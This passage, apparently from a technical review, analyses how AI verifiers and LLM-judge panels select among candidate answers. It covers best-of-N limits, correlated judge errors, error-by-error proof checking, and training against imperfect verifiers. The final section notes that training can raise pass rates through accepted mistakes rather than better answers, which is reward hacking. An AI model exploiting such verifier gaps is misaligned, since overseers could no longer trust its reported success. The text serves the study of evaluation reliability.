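Here ψ(F) is the chance that a random candidate scores below the threshold at which the FPR is F. An invalid candidate whose score is at that threshold wins only if the other N − 1 candidates all score below it, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). The integral averages this probability over all the scores an invalid candidate might get. Multiplying the average by N × (1 − *b*), the expected number of invalid candidates, gives the total chance that an invalid candidate wins, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that a valid one wins.

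With two candidates, the formula simplifies to:

improvement over one candidate = *b* × (1 − *b*) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

When choosing between two candidates, a verifier with an AUROC of 0.8 raises the success rate from 10% to 15.4%, and a perfect one raises it to 19%. AUROC fully determines the result in this case, but with more candidates, the shape of the ROC curve also matters.

### Why small trials do not predict large ones

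The following three verifiers all have an AUROC of 0.8, and the base rate is again 10%:

- Verifier A accepts 90% of valid candidates and 30% of invalid ones.
- Verifier B accepts 60% of valid candidates and no invalid ones.
- Verifier C gives its highest score to 5% of the invalid candidates, its second-highest to 68% of the valid ones, and its lowest to everything else.

| Candidates | A | B | C |
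|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| 8 | 24% | 42% | 32% |
| 16 | 25% | 64% | 34% |
| 64 | 25% | 98% | 5% |

A trial with two candidates couldn't distinguish verifier B from verifier C. With 64 candidates, verifier B almost always picks a valid answer, while verifier C does worse than choosing at random. This is because verifier C always picks a certain rare kind of invalid candidate when one is present. Batches of four seldom contain such a candidate, but 95% of batches of 64 contain at least one.

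Verifiers A and B have the same J of 0.6 as well as the same AUROC. A result by Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, explains the difference. They show that when a system submits the first accepted candidate, its shortfall from perfect success decreases in a straight line as J rises, for a given base rate and pass rate. In the terms used here, their result becomes:

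precision − *b* = *b* × (1 − *b*) × J ÷ pass rate

Verifier A accepts 36% of candidates, so its precision exceeds the base rate by 0.09 × 0.6 ÷ 0.36, or 15 points. Verifier B has the same J but accepts only 6%, so its precision exceeds the base rate by 90 points. For selecting a single answer, a strict verifier can be far better than a lenient one with the same discrimination, if the system can generate enough candidates.

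Dorner and colleagues prove that this unpredictability is general. Suppose we know a verifier's best-of-N results up to some number of candidates, and its true limit is below 100%. Another verifier can always have almost identical results up to that point but eventually reach 100% success, and a third can match them just as closely but eventually fall to zero. Success can decline only if the ROC curve's slope increases somewhere from left to right, as verifier C's does after its flat start. If the slope never increases, more candidates never reduce success, but we still can't tell from small trials whether success will level off or continue to 100%.

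The usual assumption that verifier scores follow bell curves is risky. If the scores of valid and invalid candidates follow bell curves of equal width, with the valid ones higher on average, the ROC curve is vertical at the origin. Picking the highest-scoring candidate would then almost always succeed given enough candidates, even with a weak verifier. Real verifiers probably break this assumption at the top of the score range, where a few convincing but invalid candidates get the maximum score.

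### Tests on mathematics questions

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with language models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. Each verifier reasoned about an answer and scored it from 0 to 10. In many tests it did this five times per answer, and averaging the scores gave a finer scale.

The researchers generated and scored 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions, estimated the verifiers' ROC curves, and used the curves to predict the success of both procedures. The predictions closely matched simulations that drew repeatedly from the same answers. Because the curves and the simulations used the same data, the match confirms that the formulas work with real scores, but not that new results can be forecast from a small sample. On one question, best-of-N success was almost the same for all the verifiers up to three candidates and then diverged.

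Both procedures were also tested on the full GSM8K test set and on MATH500, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. On GSM8K, the two verifiers did equally well with few candidates, but their results clearly diverged as the number grew. These models are small by current standards, so their success rates are weak evidence of how newer models would perform, but the theorems apply to any model.

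Rejection sampling did better than best-of-N for the same average number of candidates, although the difference disappeared at larger budgets. The theory predicts this when the ROC curve is concave. With a perfect verifier and 10% of candidates correct, rejection sampling needs an average of ten candidates and always succeeds, while best-of-10 succeeds 65% of the time. Rejection sampling stops as soon as it finds a good candidate, which leaves more candidates for harder problems. However, developers can't fix the compute for each problem in advance or easily generate the candidates in parallel.

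### When wrong answers have a cost

So far we have assumed that submitting a wrong answer is no worse than submitting nothing. In practice it is often worse, because a faulty program can do damage. Stroebl and colleagues examined this with HumanEval, using its original tests as the verifier and the larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct.

They found that as a system makes more attempts at a problem, the program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. This seems odd, because each attempt is independent of the previous ones. The explanation is that easy problems drop out early. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate it with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of problems are easy and the generator solves them 87% of the time, while it solves the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests pass every valid program and 25% of invalid ones. For 1,000 problems,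 these figures give:

| Attempt | Valid programs accepted | Invalid programs accepted | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 559 | 110 | 84% |
| 2nd | 85 | 61 | 58% |
| 3rd | 28 | 39 | 42% |
| 4th | 16 | 25 | 38% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a valid one does good, the third attempt is a net loss, even if computing is free. If the harm is twice as large as the benefit, the system should stop after one attempt. If it is ten times as large, the system shouldn't attempt the problems at all.

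Stroebl and colleagues found similar results in experiments with real programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a valid one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. It was sometimes much higher when the penalty was small, especially for Code Llama, whose accepted programs got worse only gradually. The researchers could not explain why the models differed in this way.

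The ceiling also limits how far repeated sampling can make up for a weak generator. A weak model can't catch up to a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if its accepted answers are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. Several models in the study could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. For 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems examined, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were valid.

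Stroebl and colleagues describe weaker models as having more "false positives", by which they mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong (one minus precision). This share can be higher for a weak model even when its false positive rate (FPR) is lower, because many more of its programs are wrong to begin with.

### Ranking candidates for the same problem

Researchers often calculate AUROC by pooling candidates from many problems. This can make a verifier look much better at choosing between candidates than it is, because giving higher scores to candidates for easy problems, where most are valid, raises the AUROC. Best-of-N compares only candidates for the same problem, so scoring easy problems higher doesn't help.

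As an extreme example, suppose 90% of the candidates for an easy problem are valid, but only 10% of the candidates for a hard problem are. A verifier scores every candidate for the easy problem 0.9 and every candidate for the hard problem 0.2. If each problem has the same number of candidates, the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each problem, all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and picking the highest-scoring candidate is the same as picking at random.

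Iyengar measured a milder version of this on SWE-bench Verified. An AI agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 software problems, and a language model acting as verifier estimated the probability that each proposed change was correct. The verifier's AUROC was 0.79 when pooled over all the problems and 0.75 within a problem. By the formula for two candidates, the pooled figure would overstate the improvement from a second attempt by about 16%. The verifier's average score for a problem correlated at 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it, so the pooled figure partly measured how difficult the problems were.

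The difference was larger in a study of chatbot responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and compared its scores with reference quality scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have brought.

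Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Some judges use even less of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10, and most scores were close to 10. When many candidates share the top score, best-of-N picks one of them at random, so its accuracy is limited to the share of top-scoring candidates that are correct.

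Asking the judge to compare two responses directly, instead of scoring each separately, can help. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which inflated the overall figures. Direct comparison also did not always help in stricter tests with four responses. The result still suggests that GPT-5 could detect many differences that its separate scores did not show.

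### Planning with a labelled pilot

Success rates from small trials are a poor guide on their own, but a labelled pilot also shows how the verifier errs. Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT that uses this information. Developers label several candidates for each problem in a set, typically of 32 problems. From these labels, SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies, how often different generators fail on the same problems, and how often the verifier accepts valid and invalid candidates. It then compares possible plans, each of which specifies which generators to use, how many candidates to draw, and how strictly or how often to check them. SPLIT predicts the success of each plan and picks the best one within a budget.

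Iyengar fitted the planner on half of the problems in each benchmark and tested it on the rest. The table shows how many percentage points each approach fell below the best plan in hindsight.

| Benchmark and verifier | SPLIT | A fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 12.35 (always use the strongest generator) |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | 0.94 (always use the strongest generator) |
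| GPQA, LLM judges | 0.02 | 2.58 (check each candidate once) |
| SWE-bench Verified, LLM verifier | 0.33 | 2.62 (always use a threshold of 0.5) |

On MATH, using the strongest generator failed at small budgets because a single candidate from it exceeded the whole budget. The difference on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the other figures slightly overstate SPLIT's performance, because Iyengar tested several versions of it and no version was best everywhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every problem was barely better than the fixed threshold, at 2.36 points. When SPLIT chose between versions automatically, it was 0.56 points below the best plan.

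SPLIT was better at ranking plans than at predicting their exact success. An error that affects every plan equally doesn't change which one is best. For accept/reject selection with a simulated verifier, SPLIT's forecasts up to 8,192 candidates were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 for a standard growth curve. The standard curve kept predicting improvement after the ceiling had taken effect.

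When the system chose the highest-scoring candidate on SWE-bench Verified, however, the growth curve had a lower average error than SPLIT, 1.6 points against 3.3. Those forecasts depended heavily on the few highest scores. Replacing the observed pattern of extreme scores with a bell curve turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7. Dorner and colleagues' theory predicts this difficulty, because a pilot contains few examples from the part of the curve that determines the result.

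### When selection does pay

In the first example, where the ceiling was 25%, picking from four candidates gave about three-quarters of the total possible improvement over using one. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N × FPR when there are N candidates. With five candidates and an FPR of 1%, they lower it by at most five percentage points.

When there is only one candidate, rejecting it leaves nothing to submit. On SWE-bench Verified, applying a verifier threshold of 0.5 to a single attempt reduced the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

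A verifier can miss many valid candidates and still be excellent for selection, as verifier B was, if it rarely gives a top score to an invalid one. A verifier may meet this condition in one subject but not in another. Iyengar tested a score called Weaver, which combines the outputs of many verifiers. Choosing the candidate with the highest Weaver score succeeded 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by LLM judges. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, it succeeded about 43% of the time, worse than the 46% to 49% from asking a single judge once.

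With a TPR of 0.9, a verifier that only accepts or rejects needs an FPR of at most about 1.1% for the accuracy ceiling to reach 90% when the base rate is 10%, and at most about 0.1% when the base rate is 1%. Proof checkers can meet this standard when the formal statement matches the intended problem. Their false rejections matter less because the system can keep sampling candidates, unless the checker rejects every valid solution the generator can produce.

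Developers can test whether a verifier is good enough by running the whole selection procedure on problems with trusted answers, using as many candidates per problem as they plan to use in practice, and measuring the share of selected candidates that are valid. With 100 independent problems, the standard error of that share is at most five percentage points, whatever the shape of the verifier's ROC curve.

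## When more judges help and when they repeat the same mistake

When one judge is too weak to pick out good candidates, a majority vote among several judges can help. It works very well if the judges err independently, meaning that one judge's mistake on a candidate doesn't make the others more likely to err on it. But LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them often helps little.

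Take judges that each have a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. A majority of three accepts a valid candidate if all three accept it, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The TPR of the vote is the sum, 0.648. The same calculation for an invalid candidate gives an FPR of 0.352. Larger panels do better still:

| Independent judges | TPR | FPR | J | Precision at a base rate of 20% |
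|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 32% |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 41% |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 58% |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 92% |

The majority vote of 101 judges can be highly accurate even if each judge is only slightly better than a coin toss. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result about juries in 1785. It requires that the judges err independently and that each is right more than half the time on both valid and invalid candidates. A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges do, so if each judge accepts 75% of invalid candidates, a large panel will accept nearly all of them.

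### Candidates that fool most judges

Iyengar models shared mistakes by giving each candidate its own acceptance probability, the chance that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. As the panel grows, the majority comes to accept every candidate whose probability is above one half and reject every candidate below it. A large panel will therefore almost always accept an invalid candidate that 75% of judges would accept.

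A majority vote lowers precision exactly when it multiplies the FPR by more than it multiplies the TPR, because the odds that an accepted candidate is valid are proportional to TPR ÷ FPR. Iyengar gives two examples with a base rate of 40%. In both, 60% of the invalid candidates fool 75% of judges and the rest fool 5%, so the FPR is 0.47 for one judge and 0.60 for a very large panel.

| Valid candidates | TPR, one judge | TPR, large panel | Precision, one judge | Precision, large panel |
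|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% convince every judge, 10% convince none | 0.90 | 0.90 | 56% | 50% |
| Each one convinces 60% of judges | 0.60 | 1.00 | 46% | 53% |

In the first example the panel accepts more invalid candidates and no more valid ones. In the second, the FPR rises just as much, but the TPR rises by a larger factor.

Iyengar then applied the condition to the verdicts of eight LLM judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine random calls raised the FPR from 0.507 to 0.534, a factor of 1.052, and the TPR from 0.931 to 0.955, a factor of 1.026. The FPR rose by the larger factor, so by the condition the extra calls lowered precision.

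The harm was very small, however. Nine calls lowered the highest achievable precision on 61% of the problems, but the average over all problems stayed at about 72%. When the system chose among up to 64 candidates, the extra calls changed its success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so on these problems they were mostly a waste of money.

On GPQA, the same procedure of taking the majority of nine calls reduced the FPR by a quarter and raised the TPR by 7%, which implies that only a minority of the judges accepted a typical wrong answer. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates predicted about twice that improvement because it did not account for how the rates varied with the difficulty of the question.

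Even a helpful panel can use too much of the budget. When each judge call used as much of the budget as generating a candidate, a system that always made nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best plan on GPQA, because much of that budget would have been better used to generate more candidates.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading LLM judges carry only about two effective votes. It comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who used a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

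effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Every judge counts as a full vote if φ is 0, while the whole panel counts as one vote if φ is 1, because the judges always err together. For Kohli's nine judges, φ was 0.391 on the main test, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would stay below 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes.

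The judges came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. SNLI is a similar test. In AlphaNLI, the judges chose which of two explanations fit a story better, and in RewardBench they chose the better of two chatbot responses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each.

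| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time. This comparison favors the single judge, because a team needs human labels to find out which judge is best. The average judge scored about 67.5% on MNLI, so a team picking a judge without labels would, on average, have done better with the majority vote.

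Unanimous agreement was also weak evidence that a label was correct. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The error correlation was 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different ones, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors from the votes. These methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, and one did worse than a simple majority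 vote on MNLI.

Some of the correlation on the language tests probably comes from ambiguous items, on which a judge can reasonably disagree with the most popular human label. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and the figure was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. None of these tests involves checking a long solution, so the exact number may not carry over to proofs or programs. However, Iyengar's finding that many wrong answers fool most judges suggests that judges share mistakes there too.

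A correlation of this size would remove most of the benefit shown in the first table. Suppose the judges with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 had errors correlated at 0.39, both among valid candidates and among invalid ones. Suppose also that acceptance probabilities followed beta distributions, which Iyengar also uses. Nine judges would then raise J from 0.20 to only 0.24, instead of to 0.47. An unlimited number would raise J to 0.26, which at a base rate of 20% would increase precision from 27% to 30%.

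### Letting a minority reject

When judges are too lenient, a panel can require more than a simple majority to accept a candidate. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged every piece. Experts labelled about 6,000 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid because they gave wrong advice or described code that did not exist.

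Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8%. The judges' high accuracy hid how little invalid feedback most of them rejected, since a judge that accepted everything would have been right 92.5% of the time.

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They compared methods by their largest error on the six labelled models:

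| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, raw verdicts | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Reject if at least four of 14 judges object | 2.8 points |
| Regression using human labels | 1.2 points |

The raw majority vote did badly mainly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or malformed, and missing verdicts counted against the feedback. For comparison, guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by at most 7 points.

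Letting four judges overrule the other ten raised the TNR from 19.2% under majority voting to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which most of the responses that verifiers disagreed about were incorrect, which also suggests that a few objections deserve attention. But the improvement is far smaller than independent judges would give. If 14 independent judges each had a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.75, a rule that rejected feedback when at least two of them objected would accept 89% of valid feedback and only 10% of invalid feedback. The actual judges accepted 69% of invalid feedback even with the four-vote rule.

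The regression uses pass rates instead of votes on individual pieces of feedback, using the formula that expresses a pass rate in terms of the base rate, TPR and FPR. Fourteen models judged by 14 judges give 196 pass rates, and the regression finds the 42 unknowns (14 base rates, 14 TPRs and 14 TNRs) that best fit those pass rates and the human labels. With labels for five models, its largest error was 1.2 points, less than half that of the best voting rule. Jain and colleagues also needed labels to find the voting rule's best threshold, which was four objections.

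The labels for five models covered roughly 5,000 pieces of feedback. According to AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the project's web page, annotation took about 200 person-hours. That is a reasonable amount of work for a team that will assess many new models on the same task. The regression assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model, which is safer here than elsewhere because the six labelled models were of similar quality, with 86.5% to 95.4% of their feedback valid. It estimates only the overall share of valid feedback, so it can't help anyone decide which feedback to show a student.

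### Checking one proposed error at a time

Asking judges the same question more times soon stops helping, so another approach is to change the question. In the earlier test by Nie and colleagues, 16 judgements per solution by gpt-oss-120b removed only 36% of the invalid solutions to research problems, and 64 judgements removed no more. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, going from 16 to 64 judgements changed the share removed from 41% to 40%.

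Their method, OSVERIFY, rests on the idea that it is easier to check whether a particular step is wrong than to search a long argument for mistakes. It keeps the aim of rejecting as many invalid solutions as possible within a fixed false rejection rate, and works as follows:

1. A language model splits the solution into two parts, then splits each part again, unless a part is too simple to divide. With the whole solution, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
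2. An *error proposer* examines each piece, with the full problem and solution in view, and lists specific errors that might invalidate the solution. It should miss as few real errors as possible, even if it raises many false alarms.
3. An *error validator* considers each proposed error separately and decides whether it is not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times per error.
4. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one error received. OSVERIFY rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

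The validator keeps valid solutions from being rejected because of the proposer's false alarms. Nie and colleagues also trained a version of the validator by reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors.

On the research problems, gpt-oss-120b separated valid solutions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions, measured against human labels. When it judged proposed errors instead, it separated substantial errors from the rest with an AUROC of 0.90, measured against labels from a stronger model, GPT-6-astra. A verifier could do well at this second task and still pass invalid solutions if the proposer missed their errors, so the results for whole solutions are more informative. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected, with gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model, at three limits on the share of valid solutions rejected.

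| Test set | Method | Limit 0% | Limit 5% | Limit 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 16 votes on the whole solution | 0% | 38% | 46% |
| | OSVERIFY | 0% | 70% | 78% |
| | OSVERIFY, trained validator | 86% | 90% | 92% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 16 votes on the whole solution | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| | OSVERIFY | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| | OSVERIFY, trained validator | 82% | 83% | 83% |
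| Research problems | 16 votes on the whole solution | 30% | 36% | 49% |
| | OSVERIFY | 50% | 58% | 61% |
| | OSVERIFY, trained validator | 58% | 62% | 63% |

OSVERIFY did better than voting in almost every case, even when both used the same amount of compute. The zero for Putnam problems implies that the untrained validator unanimously confirmed an error in at least one valid solution, so no threshold could keep every valid solution and still reject anything. Training largely fixed this. It helped most on Putnam problems, probably because more than half of the training examples came from other Putnam problems.

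On the research problems, with a 5% limit and a base rate of 1%, experts would still have to review about 45 solutions for each valid one they found, compared with about 68 after voting.

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds in this table using the same solutions on which they measured the results, which makes every method look better than it would on new solutions. The limits on false rejections are also imprecise because the test sets contain only 35 to 50 valid solutions. With 35 valid solutions, a 5% limit allows one false rejection, and a method that rejects none of them could still reject 8% of valid solutions in a much larger sample.

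They also ran a fairer test and set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. With a target of 5%, the untrained version of OSVERIFY rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions (78%) and two of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected nothing. With a target of 10%, OSVERIFY rejected 81% of the invalid solutions and voting rejected 29%. OSVERIFY's advantage over voting therefore doesn't depend on choosing thresholds with the test data, at least for competition problems.

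Nie and colleagues used OSVERIFY, with leading commercial models in place of gpt-oss-120b, to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of all 11 papers survived correction, so the papers were "invalid" only if the standard is a correct proof rather than a correct result. The published account doesn't include the number of proposed errors that experts dismissed, so the review doesn't show how often OSVERIFY raises false alarms. In another paper, on a long-standing conjecture in number theory, OSVERIFY found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI models had overlooked, which shows that repeated checks can all miss the same mistake.

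### Combining scores and splitting criteria

Weaver, the combined score that Saad-Falcon and colleagues introduced in 2025, provides some of the best evidence for combining weak verifiers. It beat LLM judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, whereas majority voting helped only on GPQA. Part of Weaver's advantage on MATH-500 may come from using scores instead of accept-or-reject verdicts. The eight LLM judges in Iyengar's experiments come from Weaver's published data, which also include scores from 19 models trained to rate answers.

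*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved a single judge in three ways. First, an ordinary judge reports only the score the language model considers most likely, but this one averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, on a scale of up to 20 points. Second, it repeated the scoring. Third, it replaced one general question about correctness with three narrower ones: whether the work met every requirement, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of errors.

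They measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task in Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line work.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from 1 level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 scoring to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

Much of the benefit came from breaking ties. The ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons, while the averaged scores never tied. In one case, the judge compared the same two attempts 100 times. It scored them equally 88 times and preferred the correct attempt 12 times. With averaged scores on the 20-point scale, it preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. The judge had detected the relevant flaw even when it gave ties, but rounding to a whole number removed the difference between the scores.

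Repeated scoring reduces random variation but not consistent bias. Kwok and colleagues found that each additional repetition helped less, which they attribute to biases the repetitions share on harder examples.

With all three changes, the verifier chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task. Success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%, so the verifier achieved 38% of the possible improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing among three models' attempts raised success from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%, a quarter of the possible improvement and only 1.4 points better than always using the best of the three models. The judge behind these gains was cheap and fairly old, but it missed most of the possible improvement on both benchmarks.

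### When judges save human labels

When the aim is to estimate how often a system is right, a weak judge can cost more human labels than it saves, and the same test applies to panels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare the number of labels needed for the same precision with and without a judge. Assuming unlimited free verdicts and the best possible mix of valid and invalid candidates in the labelled sample, the ratio is:

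labels without a judge ÷ labels with a judge = *b*(1 − *b*) × J² ÷ [*b* × √(TPR × FNR) + (1 − *b*) × √(FPR × TNR)]²

The judge saves labels only if the ratio is above 1. If half of the candidates are valid and the judge is equally accurate on both kinds, the ratio simplifies to J² ÷ (1 − J²). For the weak judges at the start of this section, this gives:

| Verifier | J | Labels needed, compared with using no judge |
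|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.20 | 24 times as many |
| Majority of nine, errors correlated at 0.39 | 0.24 | 16 times as many |
| Majority of nine, independent errors | 0.47 | 3.6 times as many |
| Majority of 25, independent errors | 0.69 | 1.1 times as many |
| Majority of 101, independent errors | 0.96 | 0.09 times as many |

Even 25 independent judges of this quality would not quite repay the labels needed to measure their errors.

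Choi and colleagues then measured the ratio for real judges. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each judged the other seven's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Only six of the 56 pairings had a ratio above 1. GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B had the highest ratio, 1.45, which means 31% fewer labels than using no judge. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its ratio was 0.25, so using it would take four times as many labels as using no judge. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, none of the 56 pairings saved any labels. GPT-5.5 had a J of 0.44 there because it accepted 40% of wrong answers.

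The verdicts also cost money. For the six favourable pairings, Choi and colleagues calculated the price of a human label above which the judge would reduce the total cost, and it ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. These figures favour the judge because they leave out the extra labelling needed to find enough correct and incorrect answers.

The comparison also puts judges at a disadvantage by using the Rogan-Gladen correction instead of tuned prediction-powered inference. Even the better method would save only a modest share of the labels, at most about 21% for GPT-5.5's error rates on MMMU-Pro if half of the answers were correct.

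A team can save about as many labels without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers by the model's stated confidence, labelled a random sample from each group in proportion to the group's size, and combined the results. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample, which would need about a quarter more labels to match it. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because it only determines the groups, and people still decide which answers are correct. When each group received the same number of labels instead, the error rose to 4.6 points.

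## What happens to the pass rate when a model is trained against the verifier

Training on a verifier's verdicts changes the generator, unlike best-of-N and rejection sampling, and so changes the candidates that the verifier has to judge. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model answers a problem several times, and each response gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it or 0 if the verifier rejects it. The training optimizes the pass rate, so the pass rate normally goes up. The increase can come from better responses or from more of the mistakes that the verifier accepts.

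### Why J scales the training signal

A widely used algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares each response with the model's other responses to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward, then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. On average, a valid response earns a reward equal to the TPR and an invalid one a reward equal to the FPR. The group average is the pass rate, FPR + J × *b*, where *b* is the base rate. Subtracting it gives:

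valid response: TPR − (FPR + J × *b*) = J × (1 − *b*)

invalid response: FPR − (FPR + J × *b*) = −J × *b*

The FPR cancels, and the two results differ by exactly J. At a base rate of 20%, the example verifier, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, gives a valid response +0.4 on average and an invalid one −0.1. A perfect verifier would give +0.8 and −0.2. If J is 0, both results average zero, and training does not push the model toward either valid or invalid responses.

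GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Gupta and Joshi point out that the scaling by J is exact only without this division. With it, the gap between valid and invalid responses in a large group is J ÷ √(pass rate × (1 − pass rate)). The gap is 1.02 for the example verifier and 2.5 for a perfect one, so the weak verifier keeps 41% of the signal instead of half. At a base rate of 1%, it keeps only 11%.

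### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict how the base rate changes during training if the verifier's errors are random:

speed of change in *b* ∝ [*b* × (1 − *b*)]² × J ÷ √(pass rate × (1 − pass rate))

Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the model improves. If J is positive, the model keeps improving, and a weak verifier only slows it down. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. The formula also implies that a model can't start learning a problem it never solves, because *b* is then 0.

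Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit test results as the truth and reversed some of them at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems, where the model started at 12.8%. The last two columns show the pass rate each verifier would have given on those problems, calculated from the error rates.

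| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 29.0% | 33.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
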